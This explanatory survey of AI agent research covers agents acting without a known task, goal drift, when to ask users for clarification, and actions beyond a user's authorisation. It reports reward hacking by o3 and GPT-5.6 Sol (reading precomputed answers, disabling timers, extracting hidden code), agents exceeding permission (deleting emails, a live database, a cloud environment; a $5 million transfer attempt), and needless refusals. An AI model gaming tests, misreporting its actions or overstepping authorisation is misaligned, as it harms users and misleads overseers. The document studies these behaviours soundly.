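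Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argues that language models have weakened part of this case. He separates two problems. The first is specifying a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would, in a form people can query and use. The second is making an AI system pursue what the function favours. He reads MIRI's writers as having considered both hard. For example, in a talk on giving advanced AI the right objectives, Soares illustrated the difficulty with a scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room.

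GPT-4, by contrast, answered most moral questions sensibly and generally did what Barnett meant instead of what he literally said. Developers could ask such a model whether an outcome is good and use its answers as the missing function. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that MIRI had expected advanced AI to misunderstand them. A year later he regretted wording that had let readers think he had.

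In the discussion under Barnett's post, Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He thinks the hard part is getting something into an AI's preferences rather than its predictions. Another commenter compared asking GPT-4 what is good to phoning a stranger with the same question. In their view, either would be a short way to specify roughly human values, but the phone call obviously doesn't solve the problem. Others objected that a system built on a language model could consult its own understanding at every step and with the full context, which nobody can do by phone.

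The best argument for treating preferences as harder to train than beliefs was that reality "bites back" only against false beliefs. A system that reasons badly about chemistry will make bad predictions, probably in other subjects too, so training corrects it. Caring less about human welfare does not make a system worse at chemistry. One critic answered that developers decide what training punishes, so if half the training examples reward good conduct, training will penalise a bad preference as much as a false belief.

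The reply described an imaginary AI that wants to calculate digits of pi but believes it will get to do so if it makes diamonds for its programmers. During training, it behaves exactly like an AI that wants diamonds. This is another case of strict ambiguity, so the critic's point holds only for preferences that show up in behaviour during training.

Barnett is right that current assistants rarely carry out everyday requests in ways that users plainly wouldn't want. But fine-tuning covers these requests best, so good behaviour on them is weak evidence about behaviour in other situations. Vojta Kovarik, another commenter, proposed a testable version of the disagreement. He accepts that current models care about people's preferences and asks whether they would do so robustly, for instance in unfamiliar situations or under much stronger optimisation.

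Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduler that knows Alice wants a video call but still books restaurants, an example of an agent whose concern for what the user wants isn't robust. It first tempts her with the curry she has been missing, and lies about vaccines only when that fails. Its goal depended on a "fixed feature" of training, the absence of a pandemic. Shah and colleagues note that training has countless other fixed features, such as cheap clean water and no world war, and that developers cannot vary them all.

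In another of their stories, a coding assistant has learned to pursue clicks on the "merge" button that accepts its work. Writing useful code is the best way to get clicks until the assistant understands enough about the world to steal money and bribe people to click. Better knowledge makes this system more dangerous, but a model that knows its behaviour is unwanted may also represent that fact internally, where developers could find it with interpretability tools.

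### Agents that act without a task

An agent can understand its instructions without using them to choose its actions. One way to test for this is to remove the instructions. If the agent still behaves the same way, something else must be guiding it.

In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 400 moments from the middle of agents' runs in three simulated worlds and replaced the task description with "xxxx". Agents move household objects around in ALFWorld, do simple experiments in ScienceWorld and shop online in WebShop. At each moment, the agent still saw its previous actions, the current situation and the available actions, but not its earlier reasoning, which might have revealed the task. The prompt asked it to think and then either act or ask the user a question. Each of five models responded ten times at every moment.

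| Model | Acted in ALFWorld | Acted in ScienceWorld | Acted in WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 81.3% | 36.7% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 72.8% | 41.9% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 88.0% | 92.3% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.5% | 91.6% | 92.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.5% | 91.8% | 99.2% |

In all its other responses, GPT-5.6-Sol asked what the task was.

Acting without a stated task can be reasonable. Some actions, such as looking around, make sense whatever the goal. Earlier actions are also evidence of the task, because the agent that chose them presumably knew it. For example, a model that is holding a phone in front of a safe has some reason to think the task is to put the phone in the safe.

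This defence is much weaker for a purchase, especially when the prompt explicitly allows questions. In one case, Qwen3.5-Plus was on a page selling curtains, with grey already selected. It noted that the prompt did not state the user's goal, reasoned that it would not have clicked on grey unless the user wanted grey, and bought the curtains. DeepSeek acted in 960 WebShop responses and acknowledged in 920 of them that it did not know the requirements. An AI judge found that all 920 actions depended on the missing details. GPT-5.6-Sol seldom acknowledged the problem, but its visible analysis was typically about 100 characters long, so we can't tell whether it had noticed.

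Liu and colleagues then sorted the moments by how strongly the context suggested a next step. In a "cued" state, the history and current situation support a particular action. For example, an agent that has picked up a phone and reached a closed safe can open it, and one that has selected every option on a product page can buy the product. In an "unresolved" state, the agent still has to choose an object, a destination, a product option or a procedure.

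In ALFWorld, GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 99.7% of its responses in cued states and 28.9% in unresolved ones. The figures were 60.2% and 1.8% in ScienceWorld, and 100% and 89.2% in WebShop. In ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, then, it usually asked when it did not know what to do next, but was much less likely to ask when it lacked only the overall goal. Qwen3-8B acted at least 87% of the time even in unresolved states.

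In a further experiment, the agents started from the beginning, so no history could reveal the goal. They received a damaged task description, and if they asked about the missing requirement, they got the full original. They asked nothing in 82.2% of these episodes. In ALFWorld the damage was often trivial, since "kettle shelf" is still clear enough. ScienceWorld is the better test because the damage could remove a rule such as "above 150°C: red box; below: green box". GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate in ScienceWorld fell from 84% with the full description to 52% with the damaged one. It failed 62 episodes with the damaged description that it completed with the full one, and it asked no questions in 59 of those failures.

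### How fine-tuning weakens the task's influence

Liu and colleagues suspected that agents learn this habit from their training records. They fine-tuned seven open models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, on successful-looking sequences of actions with the full task always included. During training, they measured the models' attention weights, which control how much a network draws on each earlier token (a word or part of a word) when it produces the next one.

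The researchers gave every version of a model the same 500 prompts and responses per world, so that changes in the text could not affect the result. They then averaged the attention weight on each token of the task description across all response tokens, layers and attention heads (parallel units within a layer). During training, attention to the task generally fell and attention to the current observation rose. In 20 of the 21 combinations of model and world, most heads attended less to the task by the end of training.

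Attention is indirect evidence, because tokens after the task description can carry information about it and a model might use the task without attending to it directly. The researchers therefore also tested behaviour by taking a recorded moment and changing only the task, so that the recorded action became wrong. For example, if the original shopper chose blue and the new task asks for red, the agent should no longer choose blue. They defined "source-action persistence" as the share of all responses that still repeat the recorded action. For each of the 458 cases, they replayed the simulation to check that the new task was still achievable.

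Persistence rose in 20 of the 21 combinations. In ALFWorld it rose from 0.6% to 14.3% for Qwen3-8B, from 2.6% to 42.9% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 6.0% to 55.0% for Ministral-8B. Part of the increase might come from models learning the required format, since unreadable responses counted as not repeating the action. But persistence also rose in 20 combinations between training steps 20 and 800, so format is unlikely to explain all of it. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on Qwen3-4B, the only model it was tried on, raising persistence in WebShop from 10.0% to 34.8%.

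Making the agent repeat its task before it acts, an obvious remedy, did not stop persistence from increasing during training. Liu and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-8B on responses from GPT-5.4 that repeated the task first. In one test, the agent was holding a phone beside a drawer, and its new task was to put two phones in a safe. It wrote "put two cellphone in safe" and then put the phone in the drawer. It could have gone to the safe instead, which the researchers verified was the first step of a seven-step solution. The example shows that having the right words in its reasoning did not make the agent act on them, although copying out a sentence is weak evidence that it understood the task.

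Their explanation is that a recorded action usually fits both the task and the context. A model can learn to predict a purchase by checking the product against the user's requirements, or by noticing that purchases follow once all the options are selected. Both methods earn the same score on that example. The feedback is correct, as it was in the option-A experiment, but this is a less clear case of goal misgeneralisation because "carry on as the context suggests" describes more than half of Ministral's ALFWorld responses in the swapped-task test, but only about a seventh of Qwen3-8B's.

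### A penalty for ignoring the task

To counter the habit, Liu and colleagues developed Task-Perturbed Negative Log-Likelihood (TPNLL), which adds a term to the training loss that penalises a model when its predictions become less dependent on the task. The negative log-likelihood of a response is calculated by taking the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave each token, then averaging over the tokens. It is lower when the model gave those tokens higher probabilities.

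For each training example, they compute this number twice. L_src is its value under the real task. L_rep is its value for the same response and context, but with a similar task swapped in. The ratio

ρ = L_rep / (L_src + ε)

measures how much the task matters, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If ρ is 1, the response is equally predictable under either task. If ρ is well above 1, the response is much more surprising under the wrong task, as it should be when the two tasks call for different actions. A frozen copy of the model from before fine-tuning supplies a reference ratio, ρ₀, for each example. The full loss is

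L = L_SFT + (λ / B) × Σ max(0, log ρ₀ − log ρ)

L_SFT is the ordinary loss for imitating the recorded responses. The sum runs over the B examples in a training batch, and λ, set to 0.3, controls the strength of the penalty. Because of the max, an example adds to the penalty only if its ratio falls below its starting value.

In an invented example, a response starts with L_src = 1.0 and L_rep = 1.5, so ρ₀ is 1.5. After some training, the response is more likely under both tasks, with L_src = 0.4 and L_rep = 0.44. The ratio has fallen to 1.1, so the penalty before weighting is log(1.5 / 1.1), or about 0.31. The model can remove the penalty by making the response less likely under the wrong task, which raises L_rep to at least 0.6.

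Using the starting ratio as the reference is sensible because some actions suit both tasks. The ratios for these actions start near 1, so the method does not require a difference where there should be none. However, the average covers the model's written reasoning as well as its action, so a model could reduce the penalty by becoming more sensitive to the task in its reasoning but not in its actions.

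The results suggest that at least some of the sensitivity affects what the agents do. TPNLL lowered source-action persistence compared with ordinary fine-tuning, and success improved on kinds of task left out of training.

| Model | Average success, ordinary fine-tuning | Average success, TPNLL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.5% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 47.1% | 52.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.8% | 40.1% |

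Qwen3-8B improved in all three worlds, with the largest gain in ScienceWorld, from 25.4% to 32.3%. When the researchers swapped in random tasks instead of similar ones, success was close to that of ordinary fine-tuning, perhaps because the recorded response was already implausible under an unrelated task. A simpler penalty that required a fixed gap between L_rep and L_src reached an average of 45.5%, so TPNLL's advantage over it is modest. A version adapted to reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-4B's success in ALFWorld from 46.7% to 59.4%, with gains of about 4 percentage points in the other two worlds.

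These are small simulated worlds with few available actions, and nobody has shown that the same penalty would help an agent that manages someone's email. Liu and colleagues also followed training only in models with at most 32 billion parameters. GPT-5.6-Sol's behaviour with the "xxxx" task looks similar, but its training might have produced it in some other way.

### Drift during a long run

An agent can also begin by acting on its task and gradually stop. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, measured this in a simulated investment firm. The system prompt gave the agent a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio, and the agent traded stocks every quarter. Each stock served either that goal or a competing one, such as profit, so the agent's trades showed which goal it was following.

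In one setting, emails from dissatisfied stakeholders and news about successful rivals nudged the agent towards the competing goal, but contained no instruction to switch. In another, the system prompt included instructions to pursue the competing goal temporarily and then return to the main one. The main drift score compares each run with an undisturbed one. If an agent puts 80% of its available budget into the right stocks when left alone and 60% under pressure, its score is 0.2. For the setting with a temporary goal, a second score measures how much the agent keeps of the stocks it no longer needs.

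All four models, which date from 2024, drifted to some extent, but the amount varied greatly with the model and the wording of the system prompt. When the system prompt merely stated the assigned goal of profit, scores under pressure ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

Some of this drift may be a change in how the agent interprets its instructions. Emails from a fund's stakeholders are evidence of what the fund wants, and a human manager might reasonably take them into account. Arike and colleagues also found that the agents' stated goals drifted along with their behaviour, whereas the agent with the phone restated its task correctly and then ignored it. The setting with a temporary goal is easier to interpret, because the system prompt explicitly told the agent to sell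 the unsuitable stocks in the second phase. In that setting, drift was stronger when the first phase had lasted longer.

Arike and colleagues link drift to models' tendency to copy patterns in the context more as it gets longer. The 2026 experiments with "xxxx" suggest that context still strongly influences much newer models, though they did not measure drift over time.

### Shortcuts that the user did not want

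Agents that cheat on tests provide more direct evidence of knowledge without compliance. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes many cases, mostly involving OpenAI's o3. It uses "reward hacking" to mean getting a high score by exploiting the scoring code or the set-up instead of solving the problem. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its program searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the scoring system had already calculated, and returned that. The program also disabled a function that the scoring system needed to time it properly.

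METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its shortcuts were what the user intended, so the question alone does not explain the "no" answers. Because o3 gave these answers afterwards, they are weaker evidence that it knew the user's intention while it was working. But METR and OpenAI also examined some of o3's private reasoning, which described the cheating in much the same way as its visible output.

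Clearer instructions hardly helped on one task, where o3 still planned to cheat in most runs whether METR told it to solve the problem in the intended way, not to cheat or not to reward hack. However, the rate of reward hacking varied between tasks. METR detected it in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks and more than 43 times as often on another, where the model could often see the entire scoring function.

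This behaviour probably began as specification gaming rather than goal misgeneralisation. METR's tests gave o3 no reward, so METR thinks the model learned to cheat in training, where cheating did earn reward. If so, the training feedback was wrong. Users of the finished model still face an agent that can say what they want but does something else.

The problem persists in newer models. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The cheating made the model's capability almost impossible to measure. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours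 if it counted as success, and METR considered neither figure reliable.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, in which a model must find a hidden string of characters without breaking the rules of the exercise. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking systems outside the exercise. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives GPT-5.4's rate as 14.1%. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than others, which AISI takes as a sign that the details of training matter.

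When AISI asked the models about what they had done, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. They often admitted the action but said it was allowed, and AISI thinks some may have misunderstood the rules. In many cases, the models' reasoning did not mention the cheating. In others, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead, and only these cases clearly show that a model knew and did it anyway.

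Stating the rules more clearly would help a model that has misunderstood them. It made almost no difference for o3 on the one task where METR tried it, so misunderstanding was probably not the main cause there.

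## Deciding whether to ask or to guess

An agent that is unsure what its user wants can often ask. But questions take up the user's time, so an agent that asked about every doubtful detail would be of little use. The agent must judge when a question is worth the interruption, and it can get this wrong even when it understands the user well.

### A rule for asking

Suppose that an agent's best reading of a request is right with probability p. A wrong guess costs L, asking costs c, and the answer settles the matter. Guessing then costs (1 − p)L on average, so the agent should ask when

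(1 − p)L > c

Suppose an agent is 90% sure what its user means, and asking a question would do 1 unit of harm by trying the user's patience. If the request is about the layout of a draft, a wrong guess might do 5 units of harm. The expected harm from guessing is then 0.5 units, which is less than the harm from asking, so the agent should guess. If the request is about which customer records to delete, a wrong guess might do 500 units of harm. The expected harm from guessing is then 50 units, so the agent should ask.

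Suppose an agent is 90% sure what the user wants, both when choosing a layout and when deleting records. Even if that estimate is exactly right, the agent could still delete the wrong records because it treats a deletion as no more serious than a layout. Inferring the user's intention slightly better would not help much. If a wrong deletion is 500 times as bad as asking the user, the agent should guess only when it is more than 99.8% sure.

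Training could easily produce this error. If mistakes did little harm in every training task, an agent that followed the rule "act on the most likely reading" would earn about the same reward as one that followed the rule "consider how much harm a wrong guess would do". The two rules would lead to different behaviour only once the agent had access to something it could not restore.

The rule assumes that asking reveals what the user wants, but users may not know the answer or may misunderstand the question. If a question gets a useful answer with probability q, and the agent otherwise has to guess as before, the condition for asking becomes q(1 − p)L > c. The agent also has options besides asking and acting on the likeliest reading. In the scratch folder, where deletion was 79% likely to be what the user wanted, sorting the files might still be the better guess, because a user who wanted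 them gone could delete them afterwards. The agent could also open a few files to find out what the user was likely to want.

A related result, the off-switch game, gives an uncertain agent a reason to defer to people. Suppose an agent's only aim is to help its user, but it doesn't know whether a particular action would help or harm them. If it acts, it can expect the average of the good and bad outcomes. If it lets the user veto the action, and the user does so exactly when the action would be harmful, it keeps the good outcomes and avoids the bad ones. Deferring is therefore never worse than acting or doing nothing. An agent that is certain of its goal gains nothing from deferring. The argument also weakens if the user makes mistakes or if consulting them takes a lot of time or effort.

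### Too many questions or too few

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested when agents ask for clarification by removing information from tasks the agents could otherwise make progress on. The tasks came from three existing benchmarks covering office work, code repair and tool use. A language model deleted one or two details from each task, such as which file to use or what counts as a "top" customer. The researchers then ran agents on the altered tasks to see whether the missing details mattered. The agents always failed on some of the 285 final versions, and on others they could reliably work out what was missing.

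The agents could question a simulated user, another language model that had the deleted details and told the agents to use their own judgement about anything else. The table gives the share of runs in which each model asked at least one question.

| Model | Office work | Code repair | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 81% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79% | 11% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 12% | 63% |
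| Gemini 3 Flash | 32% | 0% | 50% |

Pu and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 asks too much and the Gemini models too little. An AI judge found that GPT-5.2 asked too many questions in 38% of the runs in which it asked any, compared with 12% for Gemini 3 Pro and 8% for Gemini 3 Flash. The models differed less in how often they asked too little, with rates of 21% for GPT-5.2 and 27% and 31% for the two Gemini models. When GPT-5.2 could ask questions, the share of tool-use tasks it solved in at least one of three attempts rose from 42% to 74%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved by the same amount, from 39% to 71%, with fewer than half as many questions.

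In code repair, however, frequent questions helped. GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 69% to 91% with questions, while Gemini 3 Pro's rose only from 69% to 73%. Sonnet had the highest success rate without asking, at 79%, but the few questions it asked didn't improve its result, and it finished well behind GPT-5.2. Sonnet asked in most of its office runs but hardly ever about code, so it isn't accurate to describe it as generally eager or generally reluctant to ask.

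### Stopping in the right places

Asking many questions is useful only if the agent asks them when it should. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 263 pairs of tasks. The second task in each pair is the same as the first except for one change that makes it wrong to go ahead, such as a missing detail, a contradiction or a broken tool. To pass, an agent must carry out the first task and either refuse the second or ask for clarification. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that decides at random whether to act has an expected score of at most 25%.

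Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, with 59.5% and 59.4%, and the average across 17 models was 45.7%. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out but only 59.1% of those they should not have. In some tasks, the reason to stop appeared only in the result of a tool call. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the agent had received that result and went ahead anyway. Similarly, some shopping agents bought products after acknowledging that they did not know the user's requirements.

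The researchers also separated how well a model distinguishes the two kinds of task from how readily it stops. Let H be the share of tasks on which it rightly holds back, and F the share on which it holds back needlessly. Then

discrimination = z(H) − z(F)

threshold = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher threshold means that the model needs more reason to stop. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had nearly the same discrimination, 1.78 and 1.73, but their thresholds were 0.47 and 0.01. They were about equally good at recognising when something was wrong, and GPT-5.5 was much more inclined to carry on.

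A sensible threshold would depend on the stakes. About half the pairs required the agent to change something, for example by sending an email or deleting a file, and the rest required only a report. On tasks where the agents should have held back, an AI judge classed 63.0% of responses as refusals in the first group and 62.0% in the second. This comparison is crude, because a misleading report can do more harm than a badly named file. But some cases are hard to excuse. Three models, including GPT-5.1, tried to transfer $5 million from a personal bank account and failed only because it held $4,825.

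Other agents avoided harm without showing that they had recognised the danger. "Finalize" can mean save or send, and Claude Opus 4.7 took it to mean save. Liu and colleagues call this "safety-by-luck", because the model did not mention the other reading. A careful agent might also have chosen to save, since saving by mistake usually does less harm than sending by mistake, so the outcome alone does not show whether the model was careful or lucky. In another case, the same model cleared a usage history without first establishing what the user meant by "clear". The researchers picked these cases as illustrations, so the cases do not show how often such luck occurs.

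### How much an answer could help

How much a question helps depends on what information is missing. In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 48 tasks. One version was complete, and in each of the others the goal, the context or the restrictions on what the agent could do were either ambiguous or missing. They tested five models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, in each of four harnesses (the software that manages a model's tools and context), and ran every combination three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. An agent succeeded only if it finished the task and obeyed every restriction in the complete version.

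Agents that asked a question got no reply, so the researchers had to estimate what a reply would have been worth. For each run with a question, they replaced the actual result with the same system's average result on the complete task. The estimated gain is the average of

C × (F − J)

where C is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it did not, F is its average success on the complete task, and J is 1 if this run succeeded and 0 if it failed. For example, if an agent asks in 40% of its runs, fails all of those, and succeeds on 75% of complete tasks, the estimated gain is 30 percentage points.

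| Problem with the request | Success without a reply | Estimated success with a reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | – |
| Goal missing | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Context missing | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Context ambiguous | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Restrictions missing | 0.0% | 3.2% |
| Restrictions ambiguous | 33.7% | 36.8% |

Replies to the agents' questions would help most when the goal is missing, raising success by an estimated 24.1 points, compared with 9.6 points when the context is missing. Even with replies, success would stay far below the 76.5% for complete tasks, mainly because the agents seldom asked. On the incomplete versions, they asked in 26.6% of runs in a harness called NullClaw and in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in the other three harnesses.

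The estimates assume that each reply supplies everything missing from the request, so they are probably too high for the questions the agents did ask. They also exclude any gains from asking more often.

When the restrictions were not stated, agents finished 77.5% of the tasks, but none counted as a success because the agents always broke at least one rule. It is hard to blame an agent for breaking an unstated rule, but it could ask the user what it is authorised to do.

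### Well-sourced answers to the wrong question

Deep research agents search the web and academic papers, then write a long report with citations. If the agent misreads the request, the user may have to read the whole report to find out, so answering a question at the start usually takes less time. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested whether these agents ask in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, by making research questions vaguer. They removed limits such as the time or place, removed preferences about the answer, and replaced technical terms with generic words. They based these changes on 176 cases in which three junior researchers had added information to their original question after an unsatisfactory answer.

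The table gives results on one set of questions after all applicable changes. "No sign of noticing" means the agent didn't mention the gap in either its recorded reasoning or its answer. The scores, from 0 to 1, measure how well the answer covers what the original question required.

| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | No sign of noticing | Score, original question | Score, vague question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
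| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% | 0.791 | 0.294 |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% | 0.610 | 0.215 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% | 0.840 | 0.334 |

Some of this decline was unavoidable, since nobody could recover so much missing detail without asking. But even a single omission could mislead an agent. One question was about using an inhaled drug to treat bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the question didn't mention the operation, DR Tulu wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

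The citations did not become significantly less accurate, so checking them would not reveal that the report had missed the point. Stating an assumption gives the reader something to check, but it did not reliably help. In three of the four kinds of vague question, answers with a stated assumption lost more quality than answers from agents that showed no sign of noticing the gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may have noticed the gap mainly in the vaguest questions, which would bias this comparison against stated assumptions.

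### Training models to ask better questions

One way to train a model to ask is to reward the qualities of a good question. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) did this with CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter model that reads an incomplete bug report and puts all its questions to a simulated user before a separate coding agent starts work. Running the coding agent after every practice question would have cost too much, so another model judged each set of questions on four measures:

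1. The share of questions that the bug report does not already answer.
2. The share that are specific to this report, rather than stock questions or repeats.
3. The share that the user could answer, judged by whether the full report contains the answer.
4. The average importance of the information that the questions seek.

The reward is the average of the four, but a set of questions that fails one of these stages receives no reward and is not evaluated further. This prevents the model from scoring well on later measures by, for example, asking about facts it has already read. To set the weights for importance, the researchers analysed which kinds of information predicted success in 700 runs of the coding agent. Error messages got the highest weight, 0.340, and a description of the correct behaviour got only 0.105, but the data were too limited to establish the ranking firmly.

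They then tested CLARITI on 250 incomplete bug reports.

| Questions asked by | Bugs fixed | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | – |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody (full report given) | 41.6% | – |

CLARITI's lead over GPT-5 is only three bugs, so its main advantage is that it gets about the same result with 41% fewer questions. For one report of unwanted spaces in a PDF, CLARITI generated requests for screenshots, an example that reproduced the problem, and the software versions. GPT-5 also generated a question about how the typesetting program had produced the spaces, which a typical user probably could not answer.

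Without the reward for answerable questions, the coding agent fixed only 24.4% of the bugs, barely more than with no questions. Even the full version of CLARITI often asked questions that the complete bug report couldn't answer, since the report contained answers to only about 37% of them. A real user might know more or less than the report contains, but the assumption that a user's reply will resolve the uncertainty often fails.

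Another approach is to measure whether asking improves the result. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, start from a point in a conversation and continue it several times in two ways. In some continuations the agent first asks a particular question, and in the others it proceeds as it normally would. The value of the question is the difference in average task score:

g = Q − V

where Q is the average score after asking and V is the average score after proceeding. If the answer always settles the matter and the score counts the cost of asking, g equals (1 − p)L − c, so asking when g is positive is the same as following the rule. The agent never has to estimate p, L and c separately.

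This method favours questions that change what the agent does. If two flights have the same airline but different arrival times, asking which airline the user prefers would reveal something about the user without helping the agent choose a flight, but asking when they need to arrive could settle the choice. A small model, the controller, learns to predict g and asks a question only if the prediction is positive. The agent learns from the same continuations to make better use of the answers. As it improves, the value of each question changes, so the researchers keep retraining the controller.

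With a 4-billion-parameter model, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten test settings. On travel planning it reached 63.7%, compared with 50.5% for the best alternative and 26.7% for the untrained model. It was also more accurate at judging whether a request was incomplete, scoring 84.0% compared with 77.5% for the best alternative.

### Does the skill transfer?

The evidence for transfer to new tasks is weaker. CLARITI was tested on different software projects from those it was trained on, but both sets involved bug reports. CLEAT was tested in two environments absent from its training. In one it scored 57.7%, against 54.9% for the best alternative, a small lead given how much the results varied between training runs. In the other it earned 209 points for uncovering details of a user's intention, against 200.

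In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to ask questions during retail customer service, then tested it on airline tasks as well. They rewarded the model according to how much the user's answer raised the probability it assigned to the user's true goal. For comparison, they trained another copy using an AI judge's ratings of question quality as the reward.

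On new retail tasks, agents succeeded 18.3% of the time with either version, compared with 16.5% without questions. On airline tasks, the version trained on information gain raised success from 14.3% to 17.3%, while the version trained on the judge's scores lowered it to 8.0%. The two rewards had taught different habits, which a test confined to the familiar retail domain would not have shown. The exact airline figures are uncertain because there were only 50 airline tasks.

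None of these results shows that a model has learned to consider how much harm a wrong guess could do. CLARITI based its importance weights on whether the coding agent fixed the bug, without accounting for how much harm a bad fix might do. CLEAT can only learn about consequences that its task scores include. If a score treats a deleted archive and a badly chosen seat as equal failures, training on that score does not encourage the model to ask more readily about the archive.

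### The burden on the user

Pu and colleagues list three drawbacks of asking. A question interrupts the user, it delays the work until they reply, and too many questions make them trust the agent less. None of the experiments above measured these drawbacks. Their users either did not reply or were simulated, and simulated users answer at once and never get annoyed.

Agents can adjust how often they ask questions when told how disruptive an interruption would be. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was present and waiting to help, or that the user was very busy and it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. Over 300 runs, it asked the waiting user 266 questions and the busy user 124. Being able to ask raised the share of intermediate steps it got right by 25.6 percentage points with the waiting user and 16.7 with the busy one. Whether the additional 8.9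 points justifies 142 more questions depends on what the steps are for.

In the invented example, if the assistant has a 90% chance of guessing right on each of 100 requests, asking every time loses the user 100 units and prevents about ten errors. If each error would lose the user 5 units, asking prevents a loss of only 50. If each would lose them 500, it prevents a loss of 5,000. A fair number of unnecessary questions is therefore worthwhile when the work has serious consequences, but would be a nuisance in an assistant that mostly formats documents.

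A general instruction to be careful can't replace this judgement. In the experiments with paired tasks, Liu and colleagues told three models to check each request for problems, to take particular care with irreversible actions, and to refuse or ask if a check failed. Gemini 3 Flash, which had been quick to act, went from passing 40.1% of pairs to passing 62.9%, but it held back needlessly about twice as often. Claude Opus 4.7 was already cautious. It became better at stopping when it should, but its success rate on tasks it should have carried out fell from 76.1% to 56.4%, and it passed fewer pairs.

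## Staying within what the user authorised

An agent can understand a task, finish it well and still do something along the way that its user never allowed. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, give the example of Emily, who asks her agent to look through her work inbox and suggest which messages she could archive or delete. The agent returns sensible suggestions, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a handful of emails. The deleted emails were all promotions, so Emily has lost nothing important, but she had asked only for suggestions. The archiving and deleting were out-of-authorisation actions, meaning actions that go beyond what the user permitted, whether or not they cause harm.

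### Permission in ordinary language

In conventional software, an administrator specifies in advance what each account may read, change or delete, and the system blocks everything else. An agent has technical limits like these too, but it is authorised to do only what its user's words allow, which is usually much less than the limits permit. For example, an agent that corrects page numbers needs write access to the document, and that access usually lets it erase the contents too.

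People leave most limits unstated because they could never list them all. Someone who asks an agent to find cheap eggs doesn't add that it shouldn't buy any. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a journalist who asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood. It bought a dozen for about $31 and charged his card. The agent has to infer the limit from the words and the setting, just as it has to infer what "clean up this folder" means. A user who says nothing about buying might be happy for the agent to buy, but when money is involved, it is usually more likely that the user never imagined it would.

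Careful readers can disagree about whether an agent has gone beyond what the user authorised. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, a user asked an AI agent to send the dates of some performances to a booking agent. The AI agent also sent the venue, the city, the ticket tier and a short memo. A human reviewer thought these additions went beyond the request, while an AI judge treated them as ordinary context.

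A coding agent's access can let it do far more than its user authorised. According to Wang and colleagues, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access when it was assigned to fix a bug, which let it bypass the two-person approval normally required for changes to live systems. Kiro deleted and recreated the environment it was working in, which took an Amazon cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours.

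Stating a limit does not enforce it. Wang and colleagues point out that a prohibition in a prompt is one of several requests the agent weighs. In July 2025, a company founder repeatedly told Replit's coding agent not to change anything during a freeze, but it deleted the company's live database anyway. The agent later reported that it had acted without permission and that the freeze was in force.

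### An inbox and a syllabus

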